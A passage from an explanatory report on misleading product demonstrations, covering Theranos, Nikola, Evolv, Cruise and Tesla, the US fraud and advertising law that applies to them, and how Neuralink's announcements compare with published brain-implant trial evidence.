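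Poor methods do not seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies assigned patients at random about as well as the others and were better blinded, but their conclusions matched their own results less often. A sponsor can also get a favourable result from a sound study by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for large trials only when they already expect a product to succeed. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship itself produces more favourable findings, but their comparison cannot fully separate that effect from sponsors' skill in choosing products likely to succeed.

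A newer study found a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9, which makes the difference sound much larger than it is, since 92% is only 1.15 times 80%. The sample was also limited to highly cited trials, which are more likely than most to have found a treatment that worked.

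None of these figures can be applied directly to weapon scanners, but they suggest that checking only whether a sponsored test was blinded and carefully run misses part of the problem.

### A warning from an empty search

Theranos avoided publishing even sponsored research papers. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine who studies the reliability of research, noticed this when he searched PubMed, the main database of medical papers, for the company's name on 5 January 2015. *Stealth research* (Ioannidis, 2015) reported that, although the business press had covered the company extensively, the search found only two papers by Theranos employees, both unrelated to its blood tests. He called this practice "stealth research" and warned that it left people unable to tell which evidence to trust.

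The search required no leaked information and little expertise in blood testing. It showed that outsiders had no published basis for believing the tests were accurate, but it could not show that they were inaccurate. Ioannidis told *The Stanford Daily* that Theranos's lawyers tried to persuade him to recant or soften his criticism, pointing to the company's progress with the FDA. He declined. *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the company that October.

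To find out whether Theranos was an exception, Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis (2019) counted the papers of 47 "unicorns", start-ups worth more than $1 billion. Their study was a follow-up, also called *Stealth research*. Eighteen of the companies were still private, and the other 29 had "exited", for instance through a sale to a larger company. They also counted how many of the papers other scientists had cited often.

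| | Still private | Exited |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 18 | 29 |
| Papers | 425 | 413 |
| Highly cited papers | 34 (8%) | 47 (11%) |
| Companies with no highly cited paper | 10 | 12 |

The paper counts come from MedCity News' *Health unicorns’ valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds*, and the last row comes from Healthcare Dive. Two genetics companies, 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies, accounted for 196 of the first 425 papers. Three of the private companies had published nothing.

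Investors objected that papers are a poor measure of a product. Racquel Bracken of the investment firm Venrock said the sample consisted mostly of technology companies, though Cahan replied that fewer than a third were digital health companies. Bracken's objection is fair for some companies, such as Zocdoc, which had a single paper but is a website for booking doctors' appointments and has little reason to publish biology research. Nina Kjellson of Canaan Partners, another investment firm, argued that publication is only a small part of what keeps private research rigorous.

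Papers can also make a company look better than it is. Nearly half of the 34 highly cited papers were studies linking genes to traits. Such studies may be good science without showing that a customer's test result is right. Acerta Pharma had a highly cited paper and sold for more than $7 billion, but it turned out that somebody had fabricated early data about its leukaemia drug.

The later study *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups (2022)* used a measure closer to the product, scoring 224 companies from 0 to 10 on their FDA filings and registered clinical trials. According to eMarketer's *Digital health startups are generating billions, but they aren’t producing clinical outcomes*, 98 of them (44%) scored zero, and the average was 2.5. Even these scores can overstate a company's clinical evidence, because a registered trial may not have a good result.

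Ioannidis would settle for one well-documented paper supporting a start-up's central claim, and does not want start-ups to become "publication factories". He also doubts that investors can judge the science unaided, since even as a journal editor he relies on specialists to review most papers. He believes peer review would have revealed Theranos's problems early. That seems optimistic, because reviewers usually see only what a company submits, and Theranos's internal validation reports were misleading. But a published claim would have given other laboratories something specific to test.

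### Who exposed each case

| Case | Who exposed it | Record they obtained | Time to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's robots at the party, 2024 | Guests and reporters | What guests saw and heard | Days |
| Cruise's crash footage, 2023 | City officials, then a reporter | The full video | 4 days |
| Evolv's scanner test, 2021 | Trade publication and the BBC | Private report and emails | About 1 year |
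| Theranos's demonstration for Walgreens, 2013 | Former employees and a reporter | Employees' accounts, later inspection records | About 2 years |
| Nikola's film, 2018 | Short seller | Text messages and a road test | Under 3 years |
| Epic's first sepsis program, 2018 | Hospital researchers | Patients' records | About 3 years |
| Tesla's driving film, 2016 | Employees and reporters, then a litigant | Interviews, later sworn testimony | About 5 years |
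| Nate's automation rate, 2020 | Prosecutors and the SEC (alleged) | Internal messages | About 5 years, to the charges |

These times depend on the starting date chosen. Counting from Weber's review in 2008, Theranos went seven years before it was exposed. The table also leaves out misleading demonstrations that nobody has exposed, so the typical time is probably longer than the table shows.

Problems came to light fastest where outsiders already had the evidence. Guests could talk to Tesla's robots, and city officials had watched Cruise's video on a good connection. In the slower cases, the company held nearly all the relevant records, and someone had to leak them, reconstruct them or force their release.

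### Motives and mistakes

Employees usually know first, but they may see only one part of the company, as Holmes's lawyers said of Cheung. Some also have a grudge. Their accounts are more convincing when employees from different departments agree, or when an employee kept documents, as Rosendorff did before he resigned.

Reporters can bring such accounts together, but a striking story can also lead them to promote a company. In September 2013 *The Wall Street Journal* published an article saying that Theranos's devices automated more than 1,000 tests. Prosecutors say Holmes had reviewed and approved the article. Two years later John Carreyrou, a reporter at the same newspaper, exposed the company despite Holmes's efforts to stop the story.

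IPVM's reporting on Evolv was valuable, but it reads as accusatory in places. One article mentions a shooting at a theme park that used the scanners, while conceding that police had not confirmed how the guns got in. It also dates the test to October 2022, seven months after the public report came out. These faults do not affect the test results, which Evolv accepts, but they are a reason to read the documents as well as the commentary.

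Short sellers can profit even from an exaggerated accusation, so it mattered that anyone could repeat Hindenburg's road test. Short sellers also need shares to bet against. Nikola's shares began trading in June 2020, and Hindenburg published its report that September. Theranos never listed its shares, so investors who doubted the company could decline to buy but had no easy way to profit from being right.

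Litigants can force a company to hand over records and make its staff testify under oath, but usually only after losing something themselves. After the *Journal*'s articles, PFM, a fund that had once accepted Balwani's explanations, hired a private detective, who confirmed many of the details. PFM then sued Theranos, and the lawsuit produced much of the evidence that jurors saw at Holmes's trial. Fortune (2017) reports that lawyers had taken sworn testimony from 22 former employees by April 2017. But a litigant's lawyers choose questions that help their client, and a settlement can end a case before the public learns much.

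Regulators can demand records without waiting for a lawsuit, but they can miss what a company does not show them. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, when regulators visited Theranos in 2013, Holmes had them led along a route that passed only other companies' machines. In September 2015 a former employee wrote to the federal laboratory regulator about the company's practices, and the inspectors who arrived that month knew much better what to look for.

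## When does a misleading demonstration break the law?

When a misleading demonstration is exposed, the people behind it may face prison, a modest fine or nothing at all. Elizabeth Holmes received a sentence of more than eleven years. Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, received four years and then a presidential pardon. Evolv only had to change its advertising and let some schools out of their contracts. The outcome depends partly on the evidence and partly on whom the company misled. American fraud law protects people who part with money or property, and separate rules cover advertisements and reports to regulators.

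### What prosecutors have to prove

Holmes, Milton and Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, all faced charges of wire fraud, which is fraud committed using phone calls, the internet or broadcasts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, publishes standard wording that judges can use to explain the crime to jurors. *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)* lists the main elements as a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements, statements that were *material*, and an intent to "deceive and cheat". Courts elsewhere, including in New York, where Milton stood trial, word the test somewhat differently.

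A statement is material if it could naturally influence someone's decision to part with money. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone relied on it. For cases involving investors, the Ninth Circuit suggests telling jurors that a victim's gullibility or carelessness is no defence. Under that wording, PFM's failure to act on its analysts' doubts would not excuse lying to the fund.

A person cheats only if they intend to get the victim's money or property. The Ninth Circuit gives the example of a sports agent who secretly signed college athletes, against their sporting association's rules. He deceived the association, but an appeals court reversed his conviction because he had not intended to take anything from it.

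A defendant can commit fraud without wanting the victim to lose money. In May 2025 the Supreme Court held that lying to get someone into a deal can be fraud even if the victim gets full value, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025). This matters for founders, who often expect to make their investors rich. A founder who sincerely believes a statement is true does not intend to deceive, but if she knows it is false, her belief that the company will succeed is no defense.

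The lie must also concern something essential to the deal, such as price or quality. A seller who lies about a side issue but delivers the expected product at the expected price has not committed this kind of fraud.

### Could "in motion" be true and still deceive?

Saying nothing is usually not fraud unless the speaker has a duty to disclose, as a financial adviser might to a client. A half-truth can be fraud even without such a duty, because the speaker chose to raise the subject and then left out something the listener needs to know. In 2024 the Supreme Court compared an omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

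Appeals judge Hurwitz (2025) upheld the convictions of three former executives of Aequitas, a failed investment firm. The court rejected their argument that the jury might have convicted them merely for leaving things out. It approved wording that defined a half-truth as a statement that is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification.

Nikola's description of its truck as "in motion" fits that definition well. The truck was moving, but it had no motors, and Nikola claimed in the same post that it had 1,000 horsepower. Jurors may also consider the context, including Milton's earlier assurance that the truck "fully functions and works". The caption could therefore be literally true and still deceptive. To prove fraud, prosecutors would also have to show that someone meant the caption to deceive and used it to get money.

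No jury has decided that question about the caption alone. The charges against Milton centred on what he told investors around the time Nikola's shares began trading in 2020, more than two years after the film. The judge let jurors see the film, according to Teslarati's *Jurors at Nikola founder’s fraud trial will be allowed to see Nikola*, but they saw it alongside many other statements, and their verdict does not show how much it mattered.

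A demonstration can deceive without a caption or a spoken word. If staff take a guest's blood and seat the guest beside a machine that only appears to be testing it, they have conveyed a false claim. The indictment of Holmes and Ramesh Balwani listed technology demonstrations among seven kinds of deception, but again the verdicts did not single out the demonstrations.

The case against Tesla's 2016 film would be harder to prove. Its caption said that the car was driving itself, which may have been accurate, and Tesla left out facts about the map, the earlier driver takeovers and the cars then on sale. Elon Musk's emails suggest that he planned to tell the public the drive showed what Tesla's cars would be able to do in the future. A prosecutor would have to explain why Musk should have known that buyers would misunderstand, and then prove that he wanted them to.

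### Boasts and forecasts

Companies may make boasts that are too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, such as calling a truck the future of transport. Lawyers call this *puffery*. A claim that the truck has 1,000 horsepower is not puffery, because anyone with the right equipment could check it.

Forecasts also get some protection, since an honest prediction can turn out wrong. A 1995 law protects many public companies from investors' lawsuits over forecasts if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The law's protection does not cover criminal cases, start-ups whose shares are not publicly traded, or statements about the present.

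Milton's lawyer relied on this distinction. He told the jury in his opening statement that Milton's posts and interviews were about what Nikola would become, according to FreightWaves' *Trevor Milton cast as greedy villain and betrayal victim in fraud trial*. That could explain a promise to build trucks, but it is a poor explanation for telling an audience that a truck without motors already worked.

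Theranos made both forecasts and claims about past earnings. An investor testified that she had received documents projecting a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015, a year in which the company reported less than $2 million in total income. Such a large miss is suspicious, but it does not by itself prove that anyone lied. Theranos also told PFM that it had already earned $200 million, and prosecutors could compare that claim directly with the accounts because it concerned past earnings. Nguyen notes that the company's financial controller said it had no revenue in 2012 or 2013.

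### Advertisers need evidence first

Fraud cases are difficult partly because prosecutors have to prove intent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if the advertiser did not intend to mislead anyone.

The FTC also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company can break this rule without knowing that its claim is false, and finding good evidence afterwards does not excuse it. The amount of evidence required depends on the claim, the cost of testing and the harm if the claim is wrong, so claims about a weapon scanner need stronger evidence than claims about a shampoo. If a company advertises that tests have proved a claim, it must have those tests.

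In 1965, the Supreme Court considered a staged demonstration in a television advertisement for Colgate-Palmolive's Rapid Shave. The shaving cream appeared to soften sandpaper so well that a razor could shave it clean straight away. The "sandpaper" was loose sand on plexiglass. The cream could soften real sandpaper of that kind, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking. The company argued that real sandpaper looked like plain coloured paper on television.

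The Court sided with the FTC. Even if the cream had worked as shown, the company could not tell viewers they were seeing proof for themselves when they were watching a mock-up. The Court did not object to filming mashed potato in place of ice cream, which melts under hot lights, as long as the advertisement doesn't use the potato's appearance as proof of the ice cream's quality. Most companies with something to hide could easily apply this distinction.

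In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of making false or unsupported claims that its scanners would find weapons while ignoring harmless items. Evolv agreed to an order that banned it from making such claims without evidence and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. It paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing. The evidence rule fits this case well because Evolv had said its system could recognise all large tactical knives, but after the October 2021 test it had evidence that the scanner missed many of them.

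California has its own rule against misleading advertising by carmakers and dealers. In December 2025 the state's DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers by using the name "Autopilot" for a system that needs constant supervision. The DMV threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, but gave the company time to comply. In February 2026 it said Tesla had stopped using the term in its Californian marketing and would avoid the suspension. The change came more than three years after the DMV brought its case.

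### The Theranos verdicts

Holmes and Balwani had separate trials on nearly the same charges, but the two juries reached different verdicts.

| Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud against three investors, late 2013 | No verdict | Guilty |
| Fraud against three investors, 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
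| Fraud against patients | Not guilty on three counts, one dropped | Guilty on four counts |

Holmes's acquittals on the patient charges do not mean that the tests worked. One patient testified that Theranos told her she had HIV, although two later tests showed that she did not. Such results were hard to connect to Holmes, who had dealt with the major investors herself but reached patients mainly through the company and its advertising. According to Nguyen, the evidence linked Balwani to sending inaccurate results and to buying advertisements in Arizona. The two juries also heard different evidence, and neither had to explain its decision.

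Prosecutors could also have won the investor case without proving that the Edison was inaccurate. On appeal, the judges found that former laboratory directors had given expert opinions about the device without the usual checks on expert witnesses. They judged these errors harmless because other witnesses had described similar problems and prosecutors had plenty of evidence that Holmes had misled investors about other subjects, such as her company's finances and its dealings with the military.

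The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155. U.S. Supreme Court filings show that he also ordered them to repay $452 million, $397 million of it to twelve investors and most of the rest to Walgreens and the supermarket chain Safeway. The appeals court upheld the convictions, sentences and repayments in February 2025 and refused to rehear the case that December.

Balwani then asked the Supreme Court to hear his appeal. The Court's docket, *Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), shows that the government waived its right to respond. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* reports that the justices declined the case in the autumn of 2026. The refusal leaves the conviction in place without endorsing the lower court's reasoning.

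Holmes has asked the Trump administration to shorten her sentence. ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026) reported in January that the request was pending and that her release date was 30 December 2031. She may leave prison much sooner. According to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027* (2026), the authorities have approved her move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027, a little over four years after she entered prison.

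### Nikola's penalty and Milton's pardon

In December 2021 Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle with the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC's *Nikola Corporation to Pay $125 Million to Resolve Fraud Charges* (2021) says the money was to go to investors the company had misled.

Bloomberg Law's *EV Maker Nikola Seeks to Lower Priority of SEC’s Fraud Claim* (2025) reports that by July 2025 Nikola was bankrupt and had paid $45 million of the announced penalty. The company argued that paying the rest would put its shareholders ahead of the businesses it owed money to, contrary to the usual order in bankruptcy. Clean Trucking's *Nikola reaches SEC settlement over $82M in fines following liquidation hearing* (2025) describes a settlement in which the SEC accepted a $4 million cash payout and a low priority for $40 million of its claim. If the SEC collects nothing more,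 Nikola will have paid about $49 million, or 39% of the penalty.

In October 2022, a jury convicted Nikola founder Trevor Milton of one count of securities fraud and two counts of wire fraud for misleading investors (Dolmetsch and Ludlow, 2022). At sentencing, the judge said Milton had used social media to promote Nikola "in ways that were materially false" (Fortune, 2023). The judge sentenced him to four years in prison and fined him $1 million.

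President Trump pardoned Milton in March 2025. CCJ's *Trump pardons Nikola founder, convicted felon Trevor Milton* reports that Milton and his wife had given $1.8 million to a group supporting Trump less than a month before the 2024 election. Trump told reporters that people said Milton's offence was having supported him early on. In September 2025 the SEC permanently dropped its own case against Milton. It said it was exercising "its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases, so the dismissal is not a finding that he was innocent.

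The pardon removed Milton's criminal punishment but not his civil liability. Private arbitrators had ordered him to pay Nikola $167 million, about 97% of what they found his misstatements had cost the company, including the SEC penalty. An appeals court upheld the award in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nikola Founder Loses 9th Cir. Appeal to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2026). In September, a judge in Arizona ruled that the pardon does not protect him from a lawsuit by investors, according to Law360's *Ex-Nikola CEO's Pardon Doesn't Let Him Beat Investor Suit*. The next day, another judge rejected his attempt to use the pardon to rescue a claim of nearly $70 million against Nikola, according to Lewis (2026) in *The Sins Not Even Trump Can Pardon*.

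### Cruise, Nate and the Tesla crash in Florida

Cruise misled officials more than investors, so prosecutors charged it with falsifying records instead of wire fraud. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise met certain conditions. Cruise had already accepted penalties of $1.5 million from the federal road safety regulator and $112,500 from the California Public Utilities Commission. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. Losing its California permits hurt Cruise much more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

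The charges against Saniger are closer to the Theranos case. An investor had asked how often people needed to step in, so Saniger would struggle to argue that the answer was immaterial. He could argue that his figures were a projection, since he had qualified them. Prosecutors would then rely on the message putting the automation rate at "essentially zero", though an employee sent it more than a year after Saniger gave the first fund its figures. He pleaded not guilty in 2025.

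Tesla's largest reported loss in these disputes did not involve fraud law. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and injured her companion while the driver was reaching for his phone. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and held it liable for about $43 million, its share of $129 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

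Tesla asked the court to throw out the $243 million award, arguing that the victims' lawyers had misled jurors by bringing up Musk (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). The judge refused in February 2026. The jury had to decide whether the car was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings, so its verdict does not establish that the 2016 film was fraudulent. It does show that a company may have to pay large damages if it overstates what a car can do and someone relies on that claim on the road.

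### Does prosecution deter staging?

A founder deciding whether to fake a demonstration today knows that Holmes went to prison. The prospect of prison is probably a stronger deterrent than a company fine, which shareholders largely pay for. But the punishment in these cases was uncertain and usually slow.

| Conduct | Legal outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Theranos's demonstration for Walgreens, August 2013 | Holmes convicted, January 2022 | 8 years 5 months |
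| Saniger's automation figures, February 2020 | Charges, April 2025 | 5 years 2 months |
| Nikola's film, January 2018 | Milton convicted, October 2022 | 4 years 9 months |
| Evolv's claim about knives, 2021 | FTC settlement, November 2024 | About 3 years |
| Cruise's incomplete reports, October 2023 | Criminal settlement, November 2024 | About 1 year |

A start-up can raise several rounds of money in five years, and its founder may hope the product will work by then. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of punishment, though much of that research concerns street crime. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate that only about a third of frauds at large American public companies come to light. A company with a one-in-three chance of paying Nikola's $125 million penalty would pay about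 $42 million on average, or about $16 million if it owed only the $49 million Nikola seems likely to have paid.

The dates also count against a strong deterrent effect. Prosecutors charged Holmes in June 2018. About two years later, Milton made most of the statements that led to his conviction, and Saniger allegedly gave investors his false figures in 2020. The charges may still have deterred some companies, but nobody can count the demonstrations that companies decided not to stage. Both men also acted before a jury convicted Holmes.

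Settlements are quicker but may send a weaker message that the conduct was wrong. Holmes settled with the SEC in March 2018 for $500,000 and a ten-year ban on running a public company, without admitting anything. A settlement usually ends the search for evidence, so the public would have learned much less about the demonstrations if the criminal case had not followed. The SEC used to forbid defendants who settled from publicly denying its allegations, but Law360's *Justices Turn Away Case Challenging SEC's 'Gag Rule'* notes that it has dropped that policy. A company may now pay a penalty and still tell its customers that it did nothing wrong.

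### What these laws leave alone

Companies can legally show products that do not exist if they say so. Apple's 1987 film *Knowledge Navigator* showed a professor talking to a software assistant on a folding tablet. The device did not exist, and Apple presented the film as a vision of the future. A company that labels a film as a concept is not claiming that the product works, although clips that other people share may lose the label.

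A selected take is harder to classify. If a company films 190 drives, publishes the only one without problems and says only that the car completed this route, its statement is true. Its legal position would be much weaker if it called the drive typical, or showed the film to an investor who had asked how often the car failed. The same footage could be lawful or evidence of fraud, depending on what the company said about it and whom it was asking for money.

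## How do brain-implant announcements compare with published trial evidence?

Neuralink, a brain-implant company Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, has demonstrated its device mainly through films, live broadcasts and posts on its own website. These show people controlling computers with their brains, which volunteers in university trials had already done. Someone deciding whether to have brain surgery also needs to know how well the implant works on an ordinary day, how long it lasts and how often it harms people. University researchers and at least one other company have published partial answers for their own implants.

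### How an implant moves a cursor

When a person with a damaged spinal cord tries to move a hand, cells in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, still fire, but their signals no longer reach the muscles. The implant's electrodes pick up the cells' small electrical spikes, and a program called a decoder turns them into commands for a computer.

Suppose one electrode sits near cells that fire more when the user tries to move right, and another near cells that fire more when the user tries to move left. A simple decoder multiplies the change in each electrode's firing rate by a weight and adds the results. If the first electrode records 8 more spikes per second than usual and the second records 2 fewer, with weights of +1 and −1, the total is 8 + 2 = 10, so the cursor moves right. A real decoder combines hundreds of electrodes, handles vertical movement too, and may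 update the cursor a hundred times a second. It learns the weights during calibration, when the user tries to steer towards targets at known positions.

### Bits per second

Researchers usually measure cursor control with a grid of squares, as Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, did. One square lights up, the user clicks on it, and another lights up. The score combines speed and accuracy:

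bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

Here *N* is the number of squares. The formula uses *N* − 1 because its designers were thinking of an on-screen keyboard with one key reserved for undoing mistakes. With 196 squares, log₂(*N* − 1) is about 7.6. A user who makes 25 correct clicks and 2 wrong ones in a minute scores 7.6 × 23 / 60, or 2.9 bits per second.

That is also the average score of a man known as T15, who has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. He is a participant in BrainGate, a long-running trial led by American universities and hospitals. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) compared his implant with an eye tracker, which lets a person select a square by looking at it.

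| Bits per second | Implant | Eye tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 196 small squares | 2.90 | 0.80 |
| 36 large squares | 1.67 | 2.59 |

The implant scored more than three times as high as the eye tracker on the small squares, but much lower on the large ones. A company selling either device could report an accurate score that made the other look poor. Scores from different grids are therefore hard to compare, even though they share a unit.

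Whether a score is an average or a peak also matters. Neuralink's chart of its first participant's progress shows his peak score for each day, which is a real result but overstates his typical performance. For example, if someone's runs average 6 bits per second with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten will average about 7.5.

### Words and the help of a language model

Other implants decode speech. One user, T15, can no longer speak intelligibly, but 256 electrodes in his brain record activity as he tries to. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates the probability of each of the 39 basic sounds of American English. A language model then picks the most likely sequence of words. For example, if the network gives "b" and "p" similar probabilities at the start of the word after "I ate a", the language model will pick "pear" over "bear".

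Researchers score the result by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person was trying to say. If someone tries to say "please turn on the air conditioning" and the screen shows "please turn the hair conditioning", "on" is missing and "air" is wrong, so the error rate is 2 / 6, or 33%.

A language model can hide much of the uncertainty in the brain signals. Suppose a decoder gets each sound right 90% of the time and a word has four sounds. Without the language model, only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of words would be right. If the finished text is 97% accurate, the model has repaired about nine in ten of the faulty words. This helps the user, as autocorrect does on a phone, but the improvement comes from knowledge of English and would not carry over to moving a robotic arm.

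The model's mistakes also consist of real words, so onlookers may not notice them. T15 rated one of his decoded sentences, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as "mostly correct", but nobody else could have known which part was wrong.

Accuracy also depends on vocabulary size. In an earlier paper on the same man, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), the decoder reached 99.6% accuracy on the first day with a 50-word vocabulary. The next day, after more training, it reached 90.2% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Further training raised this to 97.5%.

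Neuralink released videos of speech decoding in 2026. A viewer of a short clip can't tell how many words the decoder is choosing from, whether the speaker is reading sentences from a screen, or how many other sentences came out wrong. A word error rate on sentences chosen in advance would provide most of this information if reported with the vocabulary size.

### A monkey, then a man playing chess

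In April 2021 Neuralink published a video of a macaque called Pager playing Pong without using his hands. He had first played with a joystick while the software learned how his brain activity matched his movements. Academic researchers had shown monkeys controlling cursors with brain implants nearly twenty years earlier. Neuralink's advance was mostly in the hardware, which was wireless and sat entirely under the skin.

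In May 2023, the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin a human trial. Fortune (2023) reported that the company announced the approval itself but did not describe its terms. In late January 2024, surgeons in Phoenix, Arizona, implanted the device in Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. The following month, Musk said the first patient could move a computer mouse by thinking. A commentator in Fortune (2024) defended Musk against people who assumed he was lying, but wrote that the claim needed more proof than a passing comment.

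In March, Neuralink broadcast Arbaugh playing chess on his laptop, which was good evidence that the implant worked. But chess is an undemanding test of cursor control. A move requires choosing two squares out of 64, or about 12 bits of information. That takes 1.5 seconds at 8 bits per second and 6 seconds at 2 bits per second. Few viewers would notice the difference, because players spend much longer thinking about their moves.

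Arbaugh lost function about a month after the operation, according to Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*, which would put the problem about three weeks before the broadcast. On Neuralink's chart, his daily best score for control falls from about 8 bits per second to about 2 before recovering. Arbaugh told viewers that there had been some issues, but the broadcast did not explain what had happened inside his head.

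### The retracted threads

Neuralink's electrodes sit on flexible threads, thinner than a hair, which a robot sews into the brain. Some of Arbaugh's threads had pulled out. Neuralink first described the problem in its *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), posted on 8 May, more than three months after the operation. It gave the subject one paragraph, writing that "a number of threads retracted from the brain". Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* noted that updates had been slow and came at the company's discretion.

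Arbaugh, the patient, later said that about 85% of the threads had come out, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. His brain had moved more than Neuralink had expected. When he asked whether surgeons could remove, repair or replace the implant, the company's medical team preferred to gather more information rather than operate again.

Reuters reported in *Musk's Neuralink has faced issues with its tiny wires for years* (2024) that, according to anonymous sources familiar with the matter, Neuralink knew from animal tests that the threads might retract but judged the risk too low to justify a redesign. That judgement could have been reasonable at the time, but outsiders can't assess it without knowing how many animals were involved and how often the threads retracted.

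A company running a trial reports problems to regulators and does not normally announce each one to the public. But Neuralink was already publicising the trial's successes, so in March anyone who relied on its announcements, including people considering joining the trial, had a better impression of the device than the facts justified.

Neuralink's engineers responded to the fault by changing the software to make better use of the remaining signals, and Arbaugh's score climbed back to 8.0 bits per second. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, the previous best was 3.7, from one of three people in the 2017 study. Neuralink says its own engineers score about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Even allowing for differences between grids and between peak and average scores, Arbaugh's result is impressive for an implant that had lost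 most of its threads.

When Neuralink operated on its second participant, whom it calls Alex, it reduced the movement of the brain and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reported no thread retraction. But the company published it only about a month after the operation, around the same stage at which Arbaugh's trouble had begun. Only 39% of Alex's electrodes were working, so keeping the threads in place evidently does not ensure a signal from every electrode.

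Percentages can mislead here as well, because the devices have different numbers of electrodes.

| Participant | Electrodes implanted | Share reported as working or in place | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbaugh (Neuralink) | 1,024 | 15% | 150 |
| Alex (Neuralink) | 1,024 | 39% | 400 |
| T15 (BrainGate) | 256 | More than 90% | More than 230 |

Alex has the most working electrodes, although T15's array has lost far fewer. The comparison is rough because Card and colleagues counted an electrode as active if it recorded at least two spikes per second, whereas the figure for Arbaugh is for threads. A thread that stays in place may still carry electrodes that record nothing useful.

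### What the users gained

Before the operation, Arbaugh used a stylus held in his mouth. A carer had to put it in place, he could use it only while sitting upright, and long sessions could cause pressure sores. With the implant, he could play online games and browse the internet while lying in bed. He told Neuralink that a month earlier he had thought the mouth stick "a lot better", but that the implant had since become at least as good. This mixed account is more believable than unbroken praise, though Neuralink chose which of his remarks to publish.

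Alex, a former car technician, used design software on his second day with the implant to make a mount for its charger. He also played a shooting game with both the implant and a mouth-operated joystick, so he could move and aim at the same time.

Neuralink reported that Arbaugh had used the implant for 69 hours in one week, 35 of them in research sessions. The most common daily totals on its chart are 6 to 8 hours, or 42 to 56 a week, so the company had picked an unusually busy week. After a year, according to The Debrief, the company's participants had used their implants for a combined 4,900 hours over 670 days, an average of 7.3 hours a day. People do not use a device that much if it is useless to them. The trial's stated aims include measuring quality of life, but neither of the two 2024 updates gave quality-of-life scores or a count of adverse events (medical problems during the trial,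 whatever their cause).

### The paper on the first three patients

In 2025 Neuralink submitted a paper on its first three patients to *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Michael Lawton, the head of the Barrow Neurological Institute, where the operations took place, mentioned the submission at a conference. The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review* said the paper covered overall results and safety. It also quoted a rival company's technology chief, who hoped for data on signal quality over time and on how the body tolerates the implant.

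A submission establishes only that a company has written a paper. Neuralink's paper had probably not appeared by the end of August 2026. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026), a review whose literature search ended then, gives figures for harm from several other groups' trials but none from Neuralink's. The search was not exhaustive, but it is unlikely to have missed a paper in such a prominent journal.

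Neuralink now says it has had more than 30 participants, so a paper on the first three would cover at most a tenth of them. Xing and colleagues cite a count of only 67 people with implants in long-term clinical trials between 1998 and 2023, across 21 research groups. Results from Neuralink's larger group would therefore be very informative, since the company may hold data on about half as many people as the whole field had studied in 25 years. Without a paper, outsiders are learning about the device from the participants and results that Neuralink chooses to present. As with Theranos's stealth research, the lack of a paper is no evidence that the device fails.

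### T15's two years at home

Card and colleagues also report a success, but in enough detail for readers to find its limits. Surgeons placed four small electrode arrays in T15's brain in the summer of 2023. At first he could use the system only when a researcher came to connect it. On day 281 the trial's rules changed to let his carers connect it, and after that he used it on 364 of 397 days. He communicated nearly two million words with it and kept a full-time job.

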